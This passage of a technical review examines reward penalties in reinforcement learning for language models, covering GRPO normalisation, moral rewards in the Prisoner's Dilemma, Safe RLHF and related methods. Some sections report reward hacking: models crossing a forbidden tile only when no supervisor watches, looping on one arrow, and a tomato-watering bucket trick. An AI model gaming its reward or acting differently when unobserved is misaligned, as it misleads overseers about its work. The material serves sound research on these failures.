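Rescaling has larger effects in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A penalty that is the same for every attempt therefore cancels out. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* includes a penalty of 0.05 for each turn of speaking, but notes that the penalty doesn't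 discourage speaking at all, because every attempt in the group receives it.

The size of a penalty can also have no effect on training. Suppose four attempts all fail at a task and two of them also break a rule that costs 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, which GRPO normalizes to 1, 1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 10 would give the same result. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) makes a more general version of this point about a bonus with an adjustable coefficient. In groups where every attempt fails, reducing the coefficient doesn't weaken the bonus's effect on training as long as the bonus accounts for most of the differences between attempts. Reducing it does have an effect once the coefficient is small enough for other terms to matter, such as a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions.

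When some attempts succeed, the task reward usually dominates. In *MAGE* (2026), a win earns 10, a loss costs 10 and an invalid action costs 0.5. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that dividing a combined reward by its standard deviation preserves the relative weights of its parts, so a penalty that starts out small stays small. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each part separately before adding them, in order to preserve more of the differences between attempts. With the reward sizes from *MAGE* and a group of four attempts, the two approaches give:

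| Attempt | Reward | Normalised as a sum | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no invalid action | 10 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Win, one invalid action | 9.5 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Loss, no invalid action | −10 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Loss, one invalid action | −10.5 | −1.02 | −2 |

In the last column, a clean loss is worth as much as a win with one invalid action. A designer who chose the values 0.5 and 10 presumably didn't intend that, and would have to restore the difference by weighting the two parts differently.

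*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, an agent may find one large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Its agent estimates future reward and future violations separately. It first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward among them. This precaution matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player gains at most 1 point by defecting in a round.

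### What the Prisoner's Dilemma models learned

Tennant and colleagues report averages over five training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training. About one in six of the early runs never produced a legal move. The team left such failures out of its analysis, so the averages describe only successful training and don't reflect how often training fails.

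The model trained on the penalty alone soon almost stopped defecting against cooperators. It also came to cooperate more overall, although its reward did not favour cooperating with a defector. The model trained on points minus the penalty cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs, but it also avoided defecting against cooperators. This fits the calculation, which favours cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. The results were similar when the opponent was a second learning model, though the combined and utilitarian versions defected slightly more.

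The researchers also tested whether a penalty could change a habit a model had already learned. They trained models on game points for 500 episodes and then on one of the moral rewards for another 500. These models became more cooperative, though less so during training than models that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

The experiment can't show whether the penalty worked better than telling the model to follow the norm, because the untrained model didn't give legal answers to the game prompt with or without that instruction.

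The team tested whether each model applied what it had learned to four other games with the same layout but different payoffs. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and used an opponent that moved at random. They measured "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. The penalty-trained model's regret was very low in every game. It mostly defected after its opponent had defected, and almost never after its opponent had cooperated.

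The model trained on the utilitarian reward did less well. It cooperated almost every time, even in Iterated Defective Coordination, a game where its reward favoured defecting. In that game the players get 8 points between them if both defect, 2 if both cooperate and 0 if they choose differently. Against an opponent that chooses at random, cooperating earns the pair 1 point on average and defecting earns them 4. The model probably cooperated so often because it was trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always adds 2 points to the pair's total. It could therefore earn the maximum reward in training by always cooperating, without comparing totals. Tennant and colleagues suggest much the same, and add that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

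The penalty-trained model had an easier test. Its norm doesn't depend on payoffs and requires the same behaviour in all five games, so a habit from the first game would also satisfy the norm in the other four. The utilitarian model met the norm about as well without being trained to, because a model that always cooperates never betrays anyone.

Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned to choose particular labels. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperate and "action1" meant defect, the model trained on selfish points appeared very moral because it kept choosing "action2", as it had learned to do. The models trained on moral rewards appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that using the new names "action3" and "action4"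 doesn't rule out an effect of the labels, since a model could treat the lower number as the cooperative move.

Still, the penalty-trained model must have learned more than a preferred label, because its choice in the new games depended on what the opponent had done. The evidence is weaker for situations that don't look like the training prompt. When the researchers replaced the payoff table with a story about flatmates deciding whether to clean, the models' choices were closer to random, though the models trained on the penalty or the utilitarian reward still leaned towards cooperating. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the long training and the similarity between training and test games make it hard to establish that the model generalises.

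### When doing nothing is the cheapest way to comply

Li and Shi apply penalties to rules that do not affect whether a task succeeds, such as not phoning outside business hours. An agent rewarded only for the outcome has no reason to follow these rules, and may do better by breaking them. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method almost never did, and solved the tasks about as often.

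They also used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family, with five runs for each condition:

| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
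| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Productive commands per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell almost sixfold without the agent doing less. But both versions failed about nine in ten tasks, so the result can't show whether the penalty would restrain a competent agent. Li and Shi say this still needs testing on a more capable model. They also disclose that a coding agent did the planning, programming, experiments and writing under their spoken direction and review. This and Li's position at Pine AI make an independent replication desirable.

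A penalty can fail badly when it is the only reward. Li and Shi showed this in a separate experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained it with five different rewards, three times each. One reward consisted only of a penalty for steps that produced an error, and the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. A model that attempts nothing makes no errors and gets 0, the highest reward available. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". The three rewards without a penalty avoided the collapse in every run. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached full success.

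The Prisoner's Dilemma model also had a reward made up only of penalties, but it didn't collapse, probably because it couldn't do nothing without being penalised. Any output other than a legal move carried a 6-point penalty, while cooperating carried none, so the behaviour with the smallest penalty was also the one the researchers wanted. In the Lean experiment, giving up carried the smallest penalty.

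A reward for success removes the problem only if it is large enough. Suppose success is worth 1, the model succeeds one time in ten, and a typical attempt incurs 0.3 in penalties. Trying is then worth −0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Trying would become worthwhile as the model improved, but the model can't improve if it has stopped trying.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds a related problem in training meant to stop models from making things up. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining to answer scores 0. An ideal agent would answer whenever its chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% if λ is 3. The paper analyses a model that starts out answering almost everything and so loses points on average. Training pushes this model past the ideal cut-off and towards answering nothing. The KL penalty's pull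 back towards the model's original behaviour weakens as the model answers less.

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
- Make sure that the model sometimes complies early in training, and that it can't satisfy the check by a trick.

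The first rule seems too strict as worded. Li and Shi justify it by arguing that an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps, but that reason doesn't apply to every penalty for an omission. The multi-agent penalty for ignoring a request discourages doing nothing, as does the −6 for failing to choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their argument depends on whether doing nothing is the easiest way to comply.

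The task for the fourth rule required an agent to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so it never earned the credit that would have reinforced reading it. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. After one scripted demonstration was added, the model learned the task perfectly.

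Li and Shi also tested whether a model could judge its own compliance in place of a written rule. In a customer-service task with a small model, there were 0.38 violations per episode with the written rule and 0.94 with the model's own judgement. The self-judging model caught every violation but also flagged some acceptable actions, and it never succeeded at the task. The written rule's success rate was 0.33 ± 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, although Li and Shi describe the rule as decisive in all three runs.

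Written rules helped less in τ-bench, an airline customer-service benchmark where success depends on what a particular customer wants. General rules about the order of actions made the agent stop acting. For instance, the easiest way for an agent to follow a rule to confirm before making a risky change is never to make one. More specific rules, such as not changing a basic-economy booking, avoided this collapse but on average did no better than rewarding the outcome alone. The rules could specify which changes the airline allowed, but not which of those the customer wanted. Li and Shi observe that a rule that also covered what the customer wanted would amount to a description of the task itself.

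### How models exploit written rewards

A model can also follow a written reward to a result its designer didn't want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid puzzles, which they converted to text. In some puzzles the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

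In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. The trained models took the short route and never discovered the safe one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, two of three runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although the researchers had to stop before training had fully settled. They describe the gap between reward and score as narrower for the larger model, but on these rounded figures it is 15 points for both.

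The hidden scores also rose a lot during training, from around −56 and −63, because the untrained models rarely reached the goal. Training made the models better at the task, but they kept breaking the rule. The penalty was partly at fault because it applied only to supervised crossings, while the designer objected to all crossings. But a model that had fully adapted to the written reward would still have taken the safe route when the supervisor was watching, if the penalty was large enough to justify the detour. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to insufficient exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to find the short route immediately, and GRPO reinforced that route before they had tried any others.

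Boat Race has a different flaw. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao regard completing laps as the better policy even under the observed reward, but their results suggest little difference. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24. If completing laps and stepping on and off one arrow earn almost the same reward, the written reward hardly expresses the designer's preference between them.

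In Island Navigation, a fixed penalty directly caused the smaller models to learn to head for the water. The agent loses 1 point for every step, to encourage it to reach the goal quickly, and entering the water ends the episode. An agent that wanders for the full 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that walks into the water after two steps loses only 2. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode, and that the step penalty then rewarded the mistake. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal in one run, but not in others.

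The researchers also tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, without training them on the puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13. In another puzzle, the agent has to water tomatoes but can put on a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13 and a hidden score of 3 there. These results are weaker evidence of reward hacking because the prompts included no information about the reward or the goal. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that it should complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

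A good hidden score can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly on a puzzle that tests whether an agent allows itself to be switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

Designers often respond to such tricks by adding more penalties. The mathematics reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* gives partial credit for correct steps, which a model can exploit by repeating easy ones. The 0.3 deduction for circular reasoning is meant to prevent this, and the reward deducts a further 0.5 if the model doesn't present a final answer in the required form. But the total can't fall below 0, so an attempt with 0.2 in partial credit loses all of it for circular reasoning and nothing more for leaving out the answer.

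Çağatan and Zhao tried several other remedies. They assigned credit to individual steps, told the model to explore, let it see ten previous steps instead of two, and added a bonus for varied outputs. The prompt to explore delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for variety made no difference, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. None of these remedies rewrote the reward or corrected it with human comparisons.

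## Training that combines written rules with human judgements

In some methods, people's choices determine part of the reward and a designer's written rules fix the rest. The paper on one such method has both "RLHF" and "Fixed Penalty" in its title, but the method's penalty has little in common with the −3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma run. The method modifies Safe RLHF, an earlier method in which the penalty coefficient changes during training.

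### Safe RLHF and its adjustable coefficient

In ordinary RLHF, a labeller who picks the better of two answers has to weigh all their qualities at once. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses. The complete answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, so the labeller has to decide which quality matters more.

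Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, which aims to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The policy should be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit. Training pursues this by maximising

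average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the penalty coefficient. As *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, the method alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises. If it is under the limit, λ falls, though never below 0.

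Dai and colleagues argue that a fixed λ risks overemphasising either helpfulness or safety, and they report that their method balanced the two better than a fixed weighting did. Their λ adjusts in response to a cost model trained on people's judgements, although no one rates λ directly and the designer still sets the limit.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet that limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 method replaces this limit with one that must hold with high confidence.

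### A fixed coefficient and a learned harm score

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ constant. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm − d, 0)

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 and d is the threshold above which the penalty applies. With λ = 20 and d = 0.5, an average harm of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 2. At 0.45 there is no penalty, and making the answers safer still earns nothing. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, a policy under the limit continues to earn credit for reducing its cost while λ is above 0.

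The designer fixes only the coefficient, which sets how heavily harm counts. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, as in Safe RLHF, and the harm score comes from a model trained on answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, by contrast, the researchers wrote the condition and the whole penalty themselves.

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem about how large λ has to be. Let R_max be the largest size a reward can have, positive or negative, and let ε (epsilon) be the amount by which average harm may exceed the threshold. According to the theorem, the best policy for the CS-RLHF objective stays within ε of the threshold if

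λ ≥ R_max / ε

If R_max is 10 and the tolerated excess is 0.05, λ must be at least 200, so that exceeding the threshold by more than 0.05 brings a penalty larger than the highest possible reward.

The proof assumes without justification that the best policy within the threshold earns an average reward of at least 0, although the theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max. If that policy earned −10, a policy that broke the limit and earned 10 would gain 20, so a penalty of 10 wouldn't cancel out that gain. The general condition should be λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, which is 400 in this example.

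Pandit and colleagues acknowledge using "a fixed moderate λ" and no information about R_max in practice. They set λ to 20 after trying several values. Even under the original condition, this λ guarantees only that the excess is at most R_max/20. They clip reward scores at 50, and if rewards reached 50, the permitted excess would be 2.5. Harm scores only go up to 1, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. With a threshold of 0.5, it is informative only if R_max is below 10.

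The threshold, d, is unclear. The settings give it as −0.4 and −0.5, which would keep the penalty always on, because a harm score can't be negative. Dai and colleagues' formula adds d instead of subtracting it, so the intended thresholds are probably 0.4 and 0.5.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and it limits the average learned harm score rather than actual harm or the score of each answer. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for ensuring safety only on average, but they note that their own objective does the same. If 40% of a policy's answers scored 1 for harm and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce no penalty.

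Their experiments show why they didn't choose a very large λ. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) still scored as unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every answer scored as safe, but helpfulness dropped substantially, partly because the penalty also discouraged borderline answers that were safe. The team lists having to choose λ for each task as a limitation.

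### Safety labels in place of comparisons

Pandit and colleagues also object to learning harm from comparisons. When two answers are both harmless, a labeller still has to rank one as more harmful, which could push that answer's cost above zero. Safe RLHF's safety labels are supposed to prevent this, but Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because K answers give K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs and only K labels.

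In their example, answers A and B are both safe, but B is slightly more harmful. They fix A's cost at −0.9 and assume K(K − 1)/2 comparisons between A and B, and K safety labels for B. Once K reaches about 5, the best-fitting cost for B becomes positive, so the cost model would misclassify B as unsafe.

The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their loss includes the safety labels of both answers with every comparison, so the labels add up as fast as the comparisons do. With one label for B per comparison, and A's cost still −0.9, the best-fitting cost for B satisfies

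σ(C_B) = σ(−0.9 − C_B)

which gives C_B = −0.45. The cost model would correctly treat B as safe however many comparisons there were.

The team's measurements support the change better than this argument does. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF dataset, the original cost model wrongly flagged 422 of 466 safe answers. A CS-RLHF cost model trained on the same dataset wrongly flagged 22 but missed 8 of the 534 unsafe answers, while the original missed none. The original model's error rate is surprisingly high, since Dai and colleagues reported that it separated safe and unsafe answers into two clusters. Differences in how the two teams converted scores into verdicts might explain part of the discrepancy.

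For the main version of their harm model, Pandit and colleagues used 2,500 labelled pairs of prompts and answers from a collection of about 3,680. A human expert wrote and labelled around 2,280 pairs in the collection, and the rest included material from language models that people had reviewed. People made the judgements, but they followed a designer's written rule: an answer is unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Under this rule, advice on how characters in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance was unsafe.

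The researchers tested the new penalty and the new harm score separately on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Human evaluators judged one answer to each prompt:

| Harm score | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable λ | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed λ | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable λ | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed λ | 91.5% | 85.5% |

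Changing only the objective raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points, changing only the harm score raised it by 14, and changing both raised it by 34.5. Classifications by WildGuard, a separate model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, showed a similar pattern.

The results favour CS-RLHF, but they don't show that fixing λ caused the improvement, because the new objective also stops rewarding further reductions in harm below the threshold. The size of λ matters too, and the same λ has a different effect on a harm score between 0 and 1 than on Safe RLHF's unbounded cost. A fairer test would change only whether λ is fixed.

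The abstract also overstates one result by saying that human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its win rates against Safe RLHF, on 1,172 prompts, were 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. Against another method, SACPO, they were 60% and 52%. CS-RLHF did not reach a win rate of about 60% on both measures against any of the three methods compared.

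### Rules that a language model grades

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave written rules a larger role. They began with the kind of instructions that developers write for human labellers. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified instruction might award 7 points for a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It would deduct 1 point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and give the lowest score to any answer containing forbidden content.

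The deduction is a fixed penalty, but in ordinary RLHF it would influence the model only through the labellers' scores and the reward model fitted to them. Labellers can misunderstand instructions or fill gaps with their own preferences. In one OpenAI experiment, some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users outside the US. If the instructions change, developers may have to collect the labels again.

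Mu and colleagues had a language model apply the rules instead. They divided the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" and "the answer criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. During training, the total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is a number based on the grader's estimates, and each w is the weight on the corresponding φ. If the weight for judgemental language were −2 and the grader gave a 90% probability that an answer was judgemental, that term would subtract 1.8.

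The researchers learned the weights from sets of generated answers whose ranking followed from the rules. For a request that the model should refuse, a set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and an answer with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank the answers correctly. A reward model is also learned from comparisons, but here nobody had to read the answers to decide which was better.

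People still contributed to the safety part of the reward. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The reliability of a written rule depends on the model that decides whether an answer follows it. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest model the researchers tried judged the statements with 93.6% accuracy, while the smallest was 43.8% accurate, which is worse than guessing at random between yes and no.

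The team measured success with an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is high only if both are high. The rule-based method scored 97.1. A model trained on human feedback about safety scored 91.7, largely because it refused too many acceptable requests. A model trained only to be helpful, with no separate safety reward, scored 95.8, which is 1.3 points below the rule-based method.

OpenAI's method is one of several that combine written rules with human judgements. Researchers also wrote specific rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, but they used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to train a reward model to detect violations. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using written principles, and a reward model learns from those comparisons along with human data. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful"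 leaves the definition of harmful to the model. Their own rules leave less open to interpretation but require people to specify the desired behaviour in more detail.

Rubrics make the criteria even more specific by tailoring them to each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a checklist for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from, and a judge model score answers against it. In one version, the researchers gave each criterion a fixed weight based on its importance. In another, the judge considered the whole checklist and gave a single score. A medical rubric could deduct points for omitting a warning, much as a hand-written penalty would, but one model writes the condition and another checks whether it applies.

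### A language rule in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a simpler rule while training its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model tended to mix languages in the reasoning it wrote before answering. The team created a reward equal to the share of words in that reasoning that were in the target language, and added it to the reward for a correct answer. If 40 out of 400 words were in another language, the language reward would be 0.9 instead of 1.

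DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that the extra reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but wrote that it "aligns with human preferences" because it makes the reasoning easier to read. That phrase describes a result the team expected people to like, but the reward formula was not fitted to anyone's choices and would have been the same if readers had preferred mixed languages. A later training stage did use reward models based on human preferences for general requests, so DeepSeek-R1's training combined both kinds of reward.

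### Repairing a written reward with comparisons

Comparisons can also correct a reward that a designer has already written. Designers usually make such corrections themselves: they train an agent, notice that it has found a loophole, and edit the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The reward becomes

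corrected reward = written reward + g

where g is a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons. The method also needs a reference policy, which might come from a few human demonstrations. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, compares that policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, and uses all the comparisons collected so far to update g.

Consider four options and a reference policy that always chooses B:

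| Option | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 12 |

A policy trained on the written reward chooses A. A labeller prefers B, so the method lowers A's reward below 5. The next policy chooses C, which is better than B, and the labeller agrees. The corrected reward already ranks C above B, so the method makes no further change and never finds D. If D were not an option, a single comparison would have been enough to find the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use similar examples to show where the method works well and where it can stop too early.

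Two extra terms in the loss produce this behaviour. One discourages corrections when the written reward already agrees with the labeller. The other applies when they disagree, and pushes the network to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour rather than raise it for the preferred one. The comparisons therefore mostly teach the network where to add penalties and how large to make them. Both terms weaken as the reward improves, so the network can still make other corrections.

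The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with flawed written rewards. In a traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the road could go faster. In a pandemic task, the reward didn't include the political downsides of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict lockdowns in place even when few people were infected. The other tasks were giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, where financial cost counted for more than health in the reward, and a version of the tomato-watering puzzle.

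A simulated labeller, rather than people, compared the agents' episodes using the true reward, and made mistakes with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. In each round it supplied 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simulation because collecting this many judgements from experts would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues' human raters had compared only short clips.

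The main alternative used Christiano and colleagues' approach to learn a reward entirely from comparisons, and could also use behaviour from the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR performed substantially better than all the alternatives in every task except traffic, where it matched learning from comparisons alone. It also tended to be more stable across rounds.

The tomato puzzle shows why the written reward helped. The true reward counts each tomato only the first time the agent waters it. After 1,800 comparisons, the method without a written reward had learned that standing on a tomato tile was good, so its policy stayed on one tile and left the other tomatoes dry. PBRR started with a written reward that already described the task fairly well and mainly had to correct the extra credit for a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered.

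The original results averaged three runs. With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the comparisons began. An advantage in only one round is a lenient test, but PBRR's average was also at least as high as the others' in every round from the second onwards.

The benefit depends on the written reward containing some useful information. When the researchers started with a random reward in the tomato puzzle, PBRR didn't recover near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning from comparisons alone in such cases. Performance also fell when they made the labeller much noisier, so that it was right only 75% of the time on a comparison it would otherwise have judged correctly 90% of the time. In the insulin task, training a new policy for much longer on the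 repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair hadn't eliminated over-optimisation. The results support correcting a reasonable written reward, but whether people could reliably compare such long episodes remains untested.

### Sources of judgement in each system

The table leaves out KL penalties and similar training settings.

| System | Who supplied the judgement | In what form | What was learned | What was fixed by hand |
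|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and safety labels | Reward model and cost model; λ adjusts to the measured cost | Harm categories and the limit on average cost |
| CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues | Human labellers | Comparisons for helpfulness and safety labels for harm | Reward model and harm score | λ, the threshold and the definition of "unsafe" |
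| Rule Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues | Human labellers for helpfulness; OpenAI researchers and a grader model for safety | Comparisons, written rules and 518 labelled answers | Reward model, and weights fitted to synthetic comparisons | Rules, yes-or-no statements and the grader's instructions |
| Constitutional AI | People and a language model | Human data, and model comparisons based on written principles | Reward model | Principles |
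| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | Language models, usually with reference answers | Scores against a checklist for each prompt | No separate reward model | Weights of the criteria, in one version |
| Language reward in DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's developers | A formula | Nothing in this part of the reward | The formula |
| PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | The designer of the original reward and a simulated labeller | A formula and comparisons of episodes | Correction to the reward | Original reward |

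## Experiments in which a formula stands in for the human

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method with a simulated labeller, but they still named one of the competing methods "Online-RLHF". That method follows the steps of RLHF, fitting five reward models to the simulated labeller's comparisons and training a policy on them. Many researchers test preference learning with simulated labellers. Others have kept the reinforcement learning and the KL penalty but replaced the reward model with a formula, such as one that scores answers only by length.

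### Simulated labellers

A simulated labeller is a program that makes choices using a reward someone has already written. The learner receives only those choices, and the researchers then check how well the trained policy scores on the original reward.

Christiano and colleagues did this in one condition of their 2017 experiments, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned it into a benchmark with four simulated robot tasks. They gave two reasons for leaving people out. Human raters are too slow for quick tests, and no one has access to a person's true reward function, so there would be nothing to measure the trained agent against. But they considered a labeller that never errs unrealistic, so they added five with one fault each. The last column below shows what each would do with two clips whose rewards total 5 and 4:

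| Labeller | Fault | Choice between 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always 5 |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random, with odds from the Bradley-Terry formula | 5 in 73% of cases |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices | 5 in 90% of cases |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold | No answer if the threshold is above 5 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | A tie if the threshold is above 1 |
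| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Possibly 4, if that clip ended better |

Lee and colleagues divided each agent's score by the score of an agent trained directly on the true reward. They tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one called PEBBLE, which did better on most tasks. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken labellers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, a labeller that skipped pairs or declared ties was more useful than the oracle.

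Researchers still use simulated labellers, often to save money. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) takes the labels for its robot experiments from the true reward because human preferences are expensive to collect. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the labels come from the total of a handcrafted reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates comparisons from a reward that the agent never sees.

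A simulation also lets researchers control the labeller's faults. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) mixes reliable labellers with ones that answer at random and ones that tend to prefer the worse option. Because the researchers know each labeller's type, they can check whether the learning algorithm distinguishes them correctly. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated labellers make more mistakes when two clips look alike, as a person might.

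These faults are only as realistic as the researchers' assumptions. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a random weighting of 20 random features, and the program adds noise before it chooses. The paper describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous at this noise level and calls this a realistic amount of disagreement. But with the distributions it gives, the noise would typically reverse only about 2.5% of the choices. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) sets the labeller's reliability directly by rescaling the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.

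Tests that use a formula in place of human raters can show whether a learner recovers a known reward, how many comparisons it needs, and which kinds of error it can withstand. If a method fails with a perfect labeller, that suggests it won't work with people, but doesn't prove it. In a 2017 experiment, for example, the four-legged Ant robot learned better from human raters than from the formula. The tests can't show what people value, or whether they would notice a fault or agree with one another.

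A simulated labeller could also turn the penalty from the Prisoner's Dilemma run into preference data by comparing a betrayal, worth −3, with a permitted move, worth 0. An oracle would always choose the permitted move, whether the penalty was −3 or −30, so its choices would carry no information about the penalty's size. A stochastic labeller would choose the permitted move about 95% of the time at −3 and practically always at −30. In either case, a reward model fitted to thousands of these choices would learn nothing beyond the penalty the designer wrote.

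### A reward for length alone

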